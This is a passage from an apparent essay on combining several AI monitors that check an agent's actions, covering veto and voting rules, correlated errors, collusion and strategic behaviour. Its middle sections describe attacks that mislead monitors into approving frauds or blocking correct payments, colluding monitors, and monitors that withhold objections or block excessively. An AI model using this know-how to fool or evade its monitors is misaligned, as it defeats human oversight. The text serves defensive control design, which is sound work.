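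Extra monitors take time and money to run. A hierarchy can save some checks by running them in sequence and stopping at the first rejection. For an AI agent the saving is small, because most of its actions are good and go through every check. Three vetoes in sequence need an average of 2.85 checks per action instead of 3. When one approval is enough, the system can stop at the first approval and needs an average of 1.05. Sequential checks also take longer, and Sah and Stiglitz expect the longest delays in hierarchies. Running the monitors at the same time avoids the delay but loses the saving from stopping early.

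### What measured error rates imply

Anthropic has measured both kinds of error for the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions. The classifier first runs a fast filter on each action, then a slower stage that reasons before answering reconsiders only the actions the filter flags. The system blocks an action only if both stages object, so it is a polyarchy rather than a mutual veto.

On its own, the filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones, and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. Both stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test on, so the miss rates are rough. If 10 actions in 10,000 were bad, as in the example, adding the slower stage would allow about 809 good actions that the filter alone would block, along with one more bad one. Making the filter's objection final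 would be worthwhile only if missing a bad action did more than about 780 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

A later experiment for Anthropic suggests how much a human veto would add to a classifier's. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and the classifier blocked 937. Of the 116 that the classifier allowed, the testers blocked only 6, so giving both a veto would have reduced the share of missed commands from 11.0% to 10.4%. For independent errors, the formulas predict about 16 extra catches instead of 6.

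### When political checks pay

The monitors in the example block 5% of good actions however good the agent's proposals are. Gratton and Morelli (2020), in *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty*, model a veto player who adjusts to the quality of proposals. One politician proposes a reform and another can veto it. Each is competent with probability π. A competent proposer's reform brings voters a benefit A, and an incompetent proposer's reform does damage D. A competent veto player vetoes only bad reforms. An incompetent one can't tell good reforms from bad, and passes a share σ of all reforms to try to look competent to voters.

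The veto has a cost when a competent proposer meets an incompetent veto player who objects. It has a benefit whenever it stops a bad reform. Comparing the two, the veto improves voters' expected welfare if

D × (1 − (1 − π)σ) > A × π(1 − σ).

The factor multiplying D is always larger than the one multiplying A, so the veto always makes voters better off if a bad reform's harm is at least as large as a good reform's benefit. The model's equations imply that the veto can make voters worse off only if the benefit is more than about 2.2 times the harm.

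Even then, the veto may be worth having. It does worst when politicians are moderately competent and voters quickly learn how reforms turn out. If most politicians are incompetent, most reforms are bad and worth stopping. If nearly all are competent, even an incompetent veto player expects reforms to be good and passes most of them. When competence is moderate, a veto player who is unsure about a reform worries about approving a failure. Blocking the reform is safer for the veto player's reputation, because voters never find out whether a vetoed reform would have worked.

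Training could make an AI monitor block too much, even though it has no career to protect. This will probably happen if developers penalise the monitor for every approval that turns out badly but never check whether the actions it blocked were harmless. Developers can counter this by also penalising wrong blocks, which they can find by having people review a sample of blocked actions or by running those actions in a sandbox.

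Gratton and Morelli also warn about a veto player that exaggerates the damage from bad reforms. If it believes the ratio of damage to benefit exceeds π/(1 − π), where π is the share of proposals that are good, it will veto everything it is unsure about. When 9,990 of 10,000 proposals are good, that limit is 999. A monitor that treats a missed bad action as a thousand times worse than a blocked good one would therefore object to every action it can't judge.

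In the example, even a single monitor blocks about 55 good actions for each bad one it stops. Critics of political checks have worried about much lower ratios. Gratton and Morelli quote Orfield, who guessed in 1935 that a second legislative chamber defeats two or more good measures for every poor one. A monitor may still be worthwhile, since most blocked actions matter much less than a law and the agent can usually try something else.

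### Giving some monitors a veto and others a vote

Monitors can have different powers, and one that rarely blocks good actions is a good candidate for a veto, even if it misses many bad ones. Suppose a company requires approval from two of its three ordinary monitors, then adds a rule engine, a fixed program that compares payments with a list of approved accounts. The engine misses half of all bad actions but blocks only 0.1% of good ones. Giving it a veto halves the number of missed bad actions, from 0.28 to 0.14, and raises the number of blocked good actions only from 72 to 82.

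A weighted vote can express this rule. The rule engine's approval counts for 2, each ordinary monitor's approval counts for 1, and an action runs if the total reaches 4. By Besanson's condition, applied to one monitor at a time, a monitor has a veto only if the others can't reach the threshold. The three ordinary monitors can reach only 3, so the engine has a veto. The engine and any two ordinary monitors can reach 4, so no single ordinary monitor has one.

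If the company later adds a fourth ordinary monitor and leaves the threshold at 4, the ordinary monitors can approve an action without the engine, so the engine loses its veto even though its weight hasn't changed. A designer should therefore repeat the calculation after every change to the monitors, weights or threshold. The condition is easy to get wrong. An earlier draft of Besanson's paper included the overly broad claim that adding up scores lets approvals outweigh a veto, and a reviewer found a counterexample.

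Zanolini notes that a weighted vote can be the best possible rule when monitors fail independently, but it may not be when they fail together.

A voting rule can also give monitors a veto that isn't obvious from its name. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) simulated three validators that review software tasks and are right only half the time. Unanimity admitted 1.6% of bad tasks and refused 87.6% of good ones. A majority rule admitted 6.1% and refused 64.9%. Requiring only one approval admitted 10.5% and refused 52.5%. Even this lenient rule refused more than half of the good tasks because any validator could still veto a task with a "blocker" verdict, its most serious objection, which stops work under every rule.

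Prifti and colleagues also tested a quorum of 0.67. With three validators, this requires 2.01 approvals, which rounds up to 3, so a designer who intended to require two out of three would have created a mutual veto. In their first runs, all the rules behaved identically because the software counted warnings as approvals. Designers can easily discover such mistakes by running simulated verdicts through the actual software, as Prifti and colleagues did.

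### Keeping control when monitors collude

Average error rates are less informative if an attacker controls some of the monitors or if several of them collude. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* proposes a measure that suits these cases. A decision-maker counts as responsible for a harm if, at some point on the way to it, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A process has *k-oversight* if at least k decision-makers are responsible for every possible harm.

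In the paper's example, six factories share three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of pollutant into one of two nearby lakes, and a lake's fish die if it receives four loads. The division among three AI agents provides 2-oversight, but two agents are enough if one controls the first three factories and the other the last three. Either agent can put one load into each lake. The other can then add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake receives more than three. If fish die, each agent could therefore have prevented it alone.

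The paper proves in general that if some division of the decisions achieves k-oversight, a division among only k decision-makers can achieve it too. The proof ranks every stage by how far it is from harm. Harm has rank 0, the process starts at rank k or higher, and the rank can fall by only one at each step. At every stage before the end, at least one choice keeps the rank from falling. One decision-maker controls the stages at rank 1, another controls those at rank 2, and so on up to k. The process must pass through each of these ranks to reach harm, so each decision-maker must have allowed a fall that it could have prevented. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists.

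A mutual veto provides this kind of oversight as long as the default is harmless. If three monitors each have a veto, any one of them could have stopped a harmful action alone, so they provide 3-oversight. Majority voting may provide no oversight. In another of the paper's examples, three voters unanimously decide to kill a cat, and none of them could have saved it by changing their vote alone.

If k monitors collude, k-oversight may not be enough, because the k monitors able to prevent a harm may be the ones colluding. With (k + 1)-oversight, at least one monitor able to prevent the harm is outside the colluding group. Protecting against two colluding monitors therefore requires three vetoes.

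The protection is only as good as the remaining monitor's judgment. If two of three monitors approve everything and the third misses 10% of bad actions, the three together still miss 10%. A compromised monitor can also veto everything the agent tries to do. Requiring approval from four of five monitors avoids that problem, since no single monitor can block an action. This rule can stop a harmful action that three monitors collude to approve, but only if both of the others recognise the harm and object.

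## Making sure the monitors do not fail together

The error rates calculated so far assume that monitors err independently. But three copies of one model may misjudge the same action, and the same false document may mislead three different models. These are *shared-cause failures*, in which several monitors err together because of something they share. A mutual veto misses a bad action only when every monitor misses it, so shared causes can easily account for most of the bad actions it misses.

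### What shared causes do to the arithmetic

Suppose again that each of three monitors misses 10% of bad actions, but half of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects all three. All three then miss the same 5% of bad actions because of the shared cause. On the other 95%, each monitor independently misses about one action in 19, so all three miss the same action only about once in 7,000. In total, about 5% of bad actions get past all three monitors, compared with 0.1% if all their misses were independent.

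More generally, if each of n monitors misses a share m of bad actions, and a shared cause makes all of them miss a share c, then the share that gets past every monitor is

c + (1 − c) × ((m − c)/(1 − c))ⁿ.

Adding monitors shrinks only the second term. The table compares monitors whose errors are independent with monitors that share half their errors. As before, each monitor blocks 5% of good actions.

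| Monitors with a veto | Missed bad actions, independent | Missed bad actions, half shared | Blocked good actions, independent | Blocked good actions, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 14.4% |

Shared causes also make false alarms coincide, so extra vetoes block fewer good actions than they would if the monitors failed independently. With 10 bad actions in 10,000, the second veto blocks 514 good actions for each bad one it stops, which is close to the 527 under independence. The third veto does much worse than under independence, blocking about 9,500 good actions for each bad one it stops, compared with 5,009.

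A designer in this position gains more by removing shared causes of failure than by adding monitors. If the proportion of bad actions that all the monitors miss for a shared reason fell from 5% to 1%, the same three monitors would together miss about 1.1% of bad actions instead of about 5%. Adding monitors could not bring the miss rate below 5% while the shared proportion stayed at 5%.

### Four seats under one leadership: Yugoslavia, 1991

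Shared causes of failure can be hard to see when the checks are formally separate. In 1991 Yugoslavia was led by a presidency of eight members of equal rank, who made decisions together and jointly commanded the army. Six represented the republics, including Serbia and Montenegro, and two represented Kosovo and Vojvodina, provinces of Serbia. In 1988 and 1989, supporters of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević had forced out the governments of both provinces and of Montenegro, and his allies replaced them. Serbia's leadership could then expect to control four of the eight votes.

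In March 1991 the army's commanders asked the presidency for a state of emergency and a partial mobilisation. Drnovšek, who was Slovenia's member, describes in *Escape from Hell* the three tense sessions that followed at the army's headquarters. He strongly opposed the plan, but his account includes excerpts from the transcripts. The members from Serbia, Vojvodina and Montenegro supported the army. Kosovo's member, Riza Sapunxhiu, did not, and the proposal failed by five votes to three.

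Three days after the last session, Serbia's assembly dismissed Sapunxhiu without consulting Kosovo's Albanian majority. Drnovšek calls Sapunxhiu's replacement a puppet of the Serbian regime and says the presidency then stayed split four to four until the end.

Sapunxhiu's vote had not decided the outcome, since four votes out of eight were not a majority either, but four votes were enough to block a decision. In May the chair should have passed to Croatia's member, Stipe Mesić, as a formality. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Serbia got both provinces to vote against him and Montenegro's delegate abstained, leaving Mesić one vote short of the five he needed. Later that year, according to *The Chronology of Disintegration*, the four members declared themselves an incomplete presidency and claimed that this was constitutional.

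The army also bypassed the other members. An account published by YU Historija says that the defence secretary, General Veljko Kadijević, came to act as if he had to report only to the members from Serbia and Montenegro.

Yugoslavia's presidency had eight members in 1991 but fewer than eight separate checks, because Serbia's assembly could replace the members for Serbia and Kosovo at will. Still, the four members of Serbia's bloc did not always vote together. Kosovo's member, Sapunxhiu, opposed the army although he was receiving threats by telephone and both his sons were serving as soldiers.

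An official can defy the people who control their appointment, but an AI monitor will normally follow new instructions. If one administrator can rewrite the instructions of four monitors, a single mistake or stolen password can change all four verdicts, and the four vetoes protect against that administrator no better than one would. Designers should also make sure nobody can quietly replace a monitor because it objected.

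### An early test with independently written programs

Separate control is not enough to make errors independent. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and comparing the results. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence system.

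Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of a million test cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and eight programs failed at once on two cases. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The programmers had not copied each other's work, so the shared failures came from the problem itself, parts of which were hard for everybody.

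### How often language models err alike

Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, which covered 349 models and mostly used questions with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

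Two models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. Pairs of accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 130 models, comparing those of similar ability from different developers, and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

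Newer models follow this pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they always err on the same questions. The correlation in the worked example, where half of all misses are shared, is about 0.47, so that example is not especially pessimistic.

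Researchers often convert such correlations into an *effective number* of independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an effective number of 2.2 for nine models from seven families. The effective number approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so adding more similar judges, however many, would raise it only to about 2.6. Hossain and colleagues reported an effective number of 3.5 for a panel of ten small judges.

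The effective number measures how much noise remains after averaging the judges' verdicts, not the chance that every judge errs at once, which is what matters for a mutual veto. Kohli found that all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The nine models' unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time. Each question was whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer most of 100 people chose counted as correct, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. Still, unanimous approval, which a mutual veto relies on, was much weaker evidence here than it seemed.

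Shared errors can harm a majority vote more than a mutual veto. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A mutual veto needs only one monitor to recognise a bad action, even if the majority would approve it. However, nobody knows in advance which monitor will be right, and every monitor with a veto can also block good actions.

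#### Does it help to use different developers?

The evidence is mixed on whether monitors from different model families share fewer errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the family reduced shared errors more than changing the prompt. But among leading models, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

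They found a much larger difference between leading models and small ones, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups' errors. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The small judges are still not good candidates for a veto, because they were wrong about a third of the time. A monitor that decided by coin toss would be independent of every other monitor, but it would block half of all good actions.

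A monitor can share errors with the agent as well as with other monitors. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers were more generous to models that made similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model. Chrome's Critic and the reviewer in Codex both use models from the same developer as the agent they check, so they may overlook the agent's mistakes for the same reasons the agent made them. However, the study did not measure how large this effect would be when models approve actions instead of marking answers.

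### Twelve monitors reading three sources

All these studies looked at ordinary mistakes. The payment study by Zanolini measured which monitors err together when someone is trying to mislead them.

In the study, an agent proposes to pay a supplier. Three sources contain the correct account and amount: the supplier's invoice, the company's vendor record and the supplier's web portal. Zanolini paired each source with each of four small models, made by Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google, to produce twelve monitors. Each monitor read only its own source and the agent's explanation of the payment.

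Each attack tried either to make the monitors approve a fraud or to make them block a correct payment. Zanolini tried each attack on 20 payments in a pilot and on 40 in the main study, then noted which monitors gave the wrong verdict at least half the time. This produced a list of groups of monitors that can fail together. Distributed computing uses similar lists for computers that may break down at the same time.

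In the pilot, Zanolini put both kinds of error, wrong approvals and wrong blocks, on one list. Under the standard theory, that list implied that no approval rule could be both safe (never running a bad action) and live (never blocking a good one). But the groups that wrongly approved looked very different from the groups that wrongly blocked. Zanolini therefore made a separate list for each kind of error, wrote down new predictions and tested them on new payments.

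#### Which monitors wrongly approve together

Three groups wrongly approved frauds: the four readers of the invoice, the four readers of the vendor record and the four readers of the portal. In 99.9% of the fraud tests, all the monitors that erred belonged to one of these groups.

Part of this follows from the design, since a false invoice can't mislead a monitor that never sees it. The result for the agent's explanation is more informative. Every monitor read that explanation, but it never made a monitor approve even half of the frauds in an attack. An attacker had to corrupt a source to get a fraud past these monitors.

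#### Which monitors wrongly block together

The groups that wrongly blocked correct payments were much larger, each with eight to ten of the twelve monitors, spread across all three sources. The result depended on how easily each model could be misled. All 38 attacks aimed at one or two of the model families made Mistral's model reject at least half of the correct payments, while only 9 did this to Meta's.

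These failures came through the agent's explanation. When Zanolini hid it from a copy of the twelve monitors, no attack made any of them block half of the payments.

#### When a rule can be both safe and live

The two lists determine whether a good rule exists. Suppose an attack makes a group R of monitors block a correct payment. Only the remaining monitors approve it, so a live rule must run the payment on their approval alone. Now suppose another attack can make a group A, which includes all those remaining monitors, approve a fraud. The same approvals could then come from a correct payment or a fraud, so no rule can distinguish the two.

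If M is the set of all monitors, a safe and live rule therefore requires

A ∪ R ≠ M for every group A on the wrong-approval list and every group R on the wrong-block list.

A group from one list and a group from the other must never together include every monitor. Zanolini calls this the *cross-cover condition*. When it holds, one rule that works is to run an action unless all its approvers belong to a single wrong-approval group.

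The condition can fail, for example, when one model reads the invoice, another reads the portal, and a rule engine compares the payment with the vendor record. If an attack can make both models block, a correct payment gets approval only from the engine. If someone corrupts the vendor record, a fraud also gets approval only from the engine. Because the votes are the same in both cases, the voting rule must either let the fraud through, which makes it unsafe, or stop the correct payment, which means it is not live.

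Replacing the model that reads the portal with a second rule engine solves the problem, provided the portal's data are structured enough for an engine to read. Requiring two approvals out of three is then both safe and live. An attacker who can corrupt only one source can't produce two approvals for a fraud, and if the remaining model is attacked, the two engines can still approve legitimate requests.

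By the same reasoning, a mutual veto is safe unless an attack can make every monitor approve a fraudulent payment. But if an attack can make even one monitor block a correct payment, the system is not live, because that payment won't go through.

#### What the rules did in practice

With three independent sources, Zanolini's rule runs a payment if its approvers have read at least two different sources. Zanolini compared this rule with rules that count or weigh approvals, on attacks that had not been used to set up the rules.

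| Rule for the twelve monitors | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve must approve | 0% | 99.3% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 0% | 57.1% |
| Best fixed number (5 of 12) | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Best weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approvers have read two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The two-source rule was as safe as the best rule based on counting, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%. Nearly all these correct payments were under attack at the time, so a mutual veto would block far fewer in ordinary use. But it would leave the company vulnerable to anyone who wanted to stop its payments.

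Stronger models reduce this problem but don't remove it. Zanolini also ran smaller tests on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, without fixing predictions in advance. Attempts to talk these models into blocking correct payments almost always failed. But when Opus and Astra were the monitors, a rule requiring every monitor's approval still blocked 31% of correct payments, because a monitor that reads a false record has good reason to object. Rules that required approval from two of the three sources blocked none.

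Opus also refused 30% of correct payments when the evidence looked tampered with, while Astra and Argon refused none. A company may want one monitor to be this cautious, but under a mutual veto each of its refusals blocks the payment, even when the other monitors approve.

#### The test that failed

The cross-cover condition did not hold for the twelve monitors, though Zanolini had predicted it would. One attack misled ten of them into blocking correct payments. The other two still approved the payments, but both read the invoice, and a false invoice could make them approve a fraud. No rule for these twelve monitors could therefore be both safe and live against every attack in the study. Zanolini had said in advance that such a result would count as negative, and reports it that way.

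A second planned test added a rule engine that compares each payment with the vendor record. Misleading text does not affect the engine, but a false record does. Under the attack that had caused the failure, the engine kept approving correct payments, so the approvers had now read two sources between them. The condition held again, and the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best counting rule blocked 5.8%.

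Adding the engine would not have helped under a mutual veto, because the ten misled monitors would still have blocked the payments. It helped because the rule in use could allow a payment on the engine's approval even when other monitors objected.

#### How far the results apply

The study used one artificial task with three sources that were independent by design. Many actions don't have independent sources. For a proposed change to a program, the code may be the only source, so every monitor has to read it. Wrong approvals might also spread more widely among monitors in other settings than they did in the study. Zanolini cites experiments by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which misleading text made monitors of coding agents let harmful actions through. The same text also worked on monitors it had not been written for.

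Zanolini compared how often each pair of monitors failed together under attack with what the two had in common. Failing together had a rank correlation of 0.70 with reading the same source, but only 0.01 with belonging to the same model family and −0.11 with making the same mistakes on payments that nobody had attacked. The benchmark studies may therefore be a good guide to honest mistakes but a poor guide to which monitors an attacker can mislead together.

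### Choosing monitors by what they read and who built them

A designer can look for shared causes by listing, for each monitor, what it reads, what kind of system it is and who can change it. An entry that appears more than once is a possible shared cause. For the €40,000 payment to a new supplier, the list might look like this:

| Monitor | Reads | Kind of system | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
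| 1 | The company's vendor record | Rule engine | Finance department |
| 2 | The supplier's invoice | Model from one developer | Security team |
| 3 | The supplier's portal | Model from another developer | IT department |

The entries may be less separate than they look. If the finance department copies account numbers from invoices into the vendor record, a false invoice corrupts both, and the company has two independent sources instead of three. The designer should trace where the information in each record came from. Anything the agent writes for all the monitors is also a shared source, so it is safer to give them only the structured details of the payment, such as the account number and the amount.

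Using models from different developers is a sensible precaution against ordinary mistakes, but its benefits in the studies were modest and inconsistent, which suggests that it should not be the only precaution. Using different kinds of system probably helps more. A rule engine can't be persuaded, but it can compare only fixed fields, so it may approve a duplicate payment that matches every record. A model or a person might notice the duplicate.

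People can also be a shared cause of failure. If the same tired engineer handles the alerts from all three monitors, separate departments provide little protection. Similarly, Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that normally independent institutional safeguards may weaken together when applied to a superintelligent AI, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it.

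The designer then has to decide how many of the sources must support an action. Zanolini imagines an attacker who makes the invoice and the portal look suspicious, so that the two monitors that read them each independently refuse 30% of correct payments. If two of the three monitors must approve, 91% of correct payments go through. If all three must approve, as in a mutual veto, only 49% do. But an attacker who corrupts two sources can get a fraudulent payment past the two-source rule, while a mutual veto would still stop it if the third monitor detected the fraud.

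A mutual veto may therefore suit a large payment that can wait a day, but not thousands of small payments or anything urgent.

Before relying on the monitors, the designer should test them on actions already known to be good or bad and record every verdict, not just each monitor's error rate. Suppose each of three monitors misses 20 out of 200 bad actions. If their errors were independent, all three would probably never miss the same action, since the expected number of such misses is 0.2. If all three miss the same ten actions, they almost certainly share a weakness. Comparing what the monitors read in those ten cases may reveal the cause, such as one outdated record. The tests should include deliberate attempts to mislead the monitors, and the designer should repeat them whenever a model, an instruction or a source changes.

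## Keeping each monitor attentive when others also check

The calculations so far assume that a monitor judges an action the same way whether or not other monitors also check it. People often judge differently when they know others are checking too. Someone who knows that a colleague will also review a contract may skim it, or may notice an odd clause and sign anyway, assuming the colleague would have objected if it mattered. If monitors behave like this, each added veto makes the others less reliable, even when the monitors share no other cause of failure.

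### Why a juror might vote against a private doubt

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring unanimous verdicts may not protect innocent defendants if jurors think strategically, although legal theorists have generally believed that it does. In the paper's model, one vote to acquit is enough to free the defendant, so a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A strategic juror therefore votes as if all the others had voted to convict. On a jury of twelve, those eleven votes would be strong evidence of guilt, which may outweigh the juror's own doubt. But if the other eleven reason in the same way, some of them may also be voting to convict despite doubts.

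The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each of n jurors receives a private signal, which is correct with probability p, and wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above q. In equilibrium, jurors whose signal indicates guilt always vote to convict. Those whose signal indicates innocence vote to convict with probability

σ = (pK − (1 − p)) / (p − (1 − p)K), where K = [(1 − q)(1 − p) / (qp)]^(1/(n − 1)).

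If σ comes out negative, jurors follow their signals. Otherwise, when doubting jurors vote to convict at rate σ, they have no reason to prefer either vote. If they voted to convict less often, the other jurors' votes to convict would be stronger evidence of guilt, and every doubter would want to convict. If they did so more often, those votes would be weaker evidence, and every doubter would want to acquit.

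Suppose signals are correct 70% of the time (p = 0.7) and jurors consider both errors equally bad (q = 0.5). With 3 jurors, K is 0.655 and σ is 0.158/0.504, or 31%. With 12 jurors, K is 0.926 and σ is 0.348/0.422, or 82%.

For monitors, approving an action corresponds to convicting a defendant, where a bad action corresponds to an innocent defendant and a good action to a guilty one. The table shows what happens if monitors report every doubt and if they reason like the jurors.

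| Rule | Doubts hidden | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 vetoes, honest monitors | 0% | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 3 vetoes, strategic monitors | 31% | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| 2 approvals out of 3 | 0% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 12 vetoes, honest monitors | 0% | below 0.001% | 98.6% |
| 12 vetoes, strategic monitors | 82% | 20.7% | 47.8% |
| 7 approvals out of 12 | 0% | 3.9% | 11.8% |

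When monitors vote strategically, twelve monitors with a veto each let through more bad actions than three do. They also let through more bad actions and block more good ones than the same twelve would if seven approvals were enough. Under that rule, these monitors have no reason to hide their doubts.

The effect is smaller with better monitors. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the odds that an action is bad after two approvals and one objection are only about 1 to 5,009. A monitor that treats a missed bad action as 1,000 times as harmful as a blocked good one therefore has a reason to withhold some objections. In equilibrium, three such monitors withhold about 14% of their objections. Missed bad actions rise from 0.01 to 0.11, and blocked good actions fall from 1,425 to 1,235.

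This is an improvement by the monitors' own weights. But if the company considers a missed bad action 10,000 times as harmful, the total harm rises by more than half. Hiding doubts is therefore most damaging when the monitors take bad actions less seriously than the designer does.

### How well the argument holds up

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Groups of three or six people had to decide which of two jars was in front of them. Each person had privately seen one ball, which indicated the right jar 70% of the time. When choosing one of the jars required a unanimous vote, people whose ball indicated the other jar still voted for it 36% of the time in groups of three, where the theory predicts 31%, and 48% of the time in groups of six, where it predicts 65%.

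The group decisions fitted the theory less well. The theory predicts that larger unanimous groups will make more of the errors that correspond to convicting an innocent person, but the groups of six made fewer than the groups of three. People seem to discount their doubts when a verdict must be unanimous, but not always enough to make the extra vetoes useless.

Coughlan defends unanimity in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* by adding two features of real trials to the model. One is the mistrial. In many courts acquittal must also be unanimous, so a split jury leads to a mistrial. A juror's vote then matters when all the others vote to acquit as well as when they all vote to convict, so the juror can no longer assume that everyone else has seen evidence of guilt. Under some conditions, honest voting becomes an equilibrium again.

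A plain mutual veto has no equivalent of a mistrial, because one objection is enough to keep the default. A designer could add one by sending split verdicts to a person and letting the monitors refuse an action outright only if they all object.

Coughlan also adds communication. If jurors have similar standards of proof, they can reveal their doubts honestly in a straw poll and then vote on the combined evidence. Gerardi and Yariv (2007) prove in *Deliberative Voting* that if jurors can talk freely first, all rules requiring more than one vote but less than unanimity allow the same set of outcomes. The jurors can agree on a verdict and all vote for it, so that no single vote changes the result. Unanimity is an exception because one juror can still block the agreed verdict, but it can't produce any outcome that the intermediate rules can't.

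These proofs show what discussion makes possible but don't predict what people will do. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports that Feddersen later concluded that unanimity encourages discussion less than some people had thought.

Letting AI monitors discuss each action is also a doubtful remedy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judgments usually improve when a panel of AI judges makes them but often get worse when the judges debate. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), juries of GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout agents failed to reach a verdict in 17 of 18 trials, and the GPT-4o juries averaged only about one changed vote per trial. However, those models are old and the sample is tiny.

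### When nobody reads carefully

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, every juror examines the evidence, but a reviewer may skip that work. A former university department head recalls, in the Law & Liberty essay *Too Many Steps of Review?*, documents that passed through many offices and still contained glaring errors, because everyone seemed to assume that someone else would read them. The essay argues that legislatures, presidents and courts can free ride on one another in the same way, so several reviews can be worse than one. It says this happens only some of the time and offers no measurements.

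A standard model in game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, shows how this can happen. Suppose careful reading costs each of n reviewers an amount c, and each loses L if nobody reads a faulty proposal. A reviewer is indifferent between reading and skimming when c equals L times the chance that nobody else reads. In the equilibrium where all reviewers behave alike, the chance that nobody reads is

(c/L)^(n/(n − 1)).

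If c is a tenth of L, a single reviewer always reads. With two reviewers, each reads 90% of the time, and nobody reads 1% of the time. With five, each reads only 44% of the time, and nobody reads 5.6% of the time. The model exaggerates the case against extra reviewers because it assumes one careful reader catches every fault.

AI monitors don't get tired or bored, but developers can unintentionally train them to skim. This may happen if developers reward a monitor for fast checks that use little compute and penalise it only when a bad action gets past every monitor.

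Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, applied this kind of reasoning to guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Sagan describes three ways in which adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure:

- More guards mean more chances of hiring someone who helps a thief. If each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal, ten guards have a 9.6% chance of including at least one who is.
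- Guards may shirk because they expect others to respond to an alarm.
- Managers who feel safer may take more risks, such as keeping dangerous material at more sites.

A disloyal monitor is less dangerous than a disloyal guard in one respect, because under a mutual veto it can't approve a harmful action alone. It is still dangerous if it holds passwords or can read confidential data, so a monitor should have access only to what it needs to judge actions. Sagan's point about managers applies almost unchanged, since a company that adds a third monitor and then lets its agent make payments ten times as large may end up with more risk than before.

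### Who gets the blame

Sharing a decision also changes how harshly people are punished if it fails. *Complementary Constraints* (Nzelibe and Stephenson, 2010) considers voters who can't tell whether a president is biased, for example towards military interventions. If the president intervenes alone and fails, voters punish the failure harshly in case the president acted out of bias. If Congress approved the intervention, they can be more lenient, because Congress would have stopped some of the worst ideas. The president then has less to fear from failure and may propose more, so adding a veto player doesn't always reduce the number of new policies.

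Nzelibe and Stephenson think voters usually benefit from this and may do best when the president can seek approval but doesn't have to. They acknowledge, though, that each additional participant makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible.

A similar effect could make an AI agent bolder. If developers penalise it less for harmful actions that the monitors approved, training may teach it to propose riskier ones. The monitors would then face more bad actions than the designer assumed when choosing how many should have a veto.

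*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a related problem called diffusion of responsibility, in which several agents could each have prevented a harm, so each can blame the others. A mutual veto always creates this overlap, since more than one monitor can block the same action. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* counts the overlap as protection, but it protects only if the monitors use their vetoes, so somebody has to check each monitor's record separately.

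### Whether AI monitors relax

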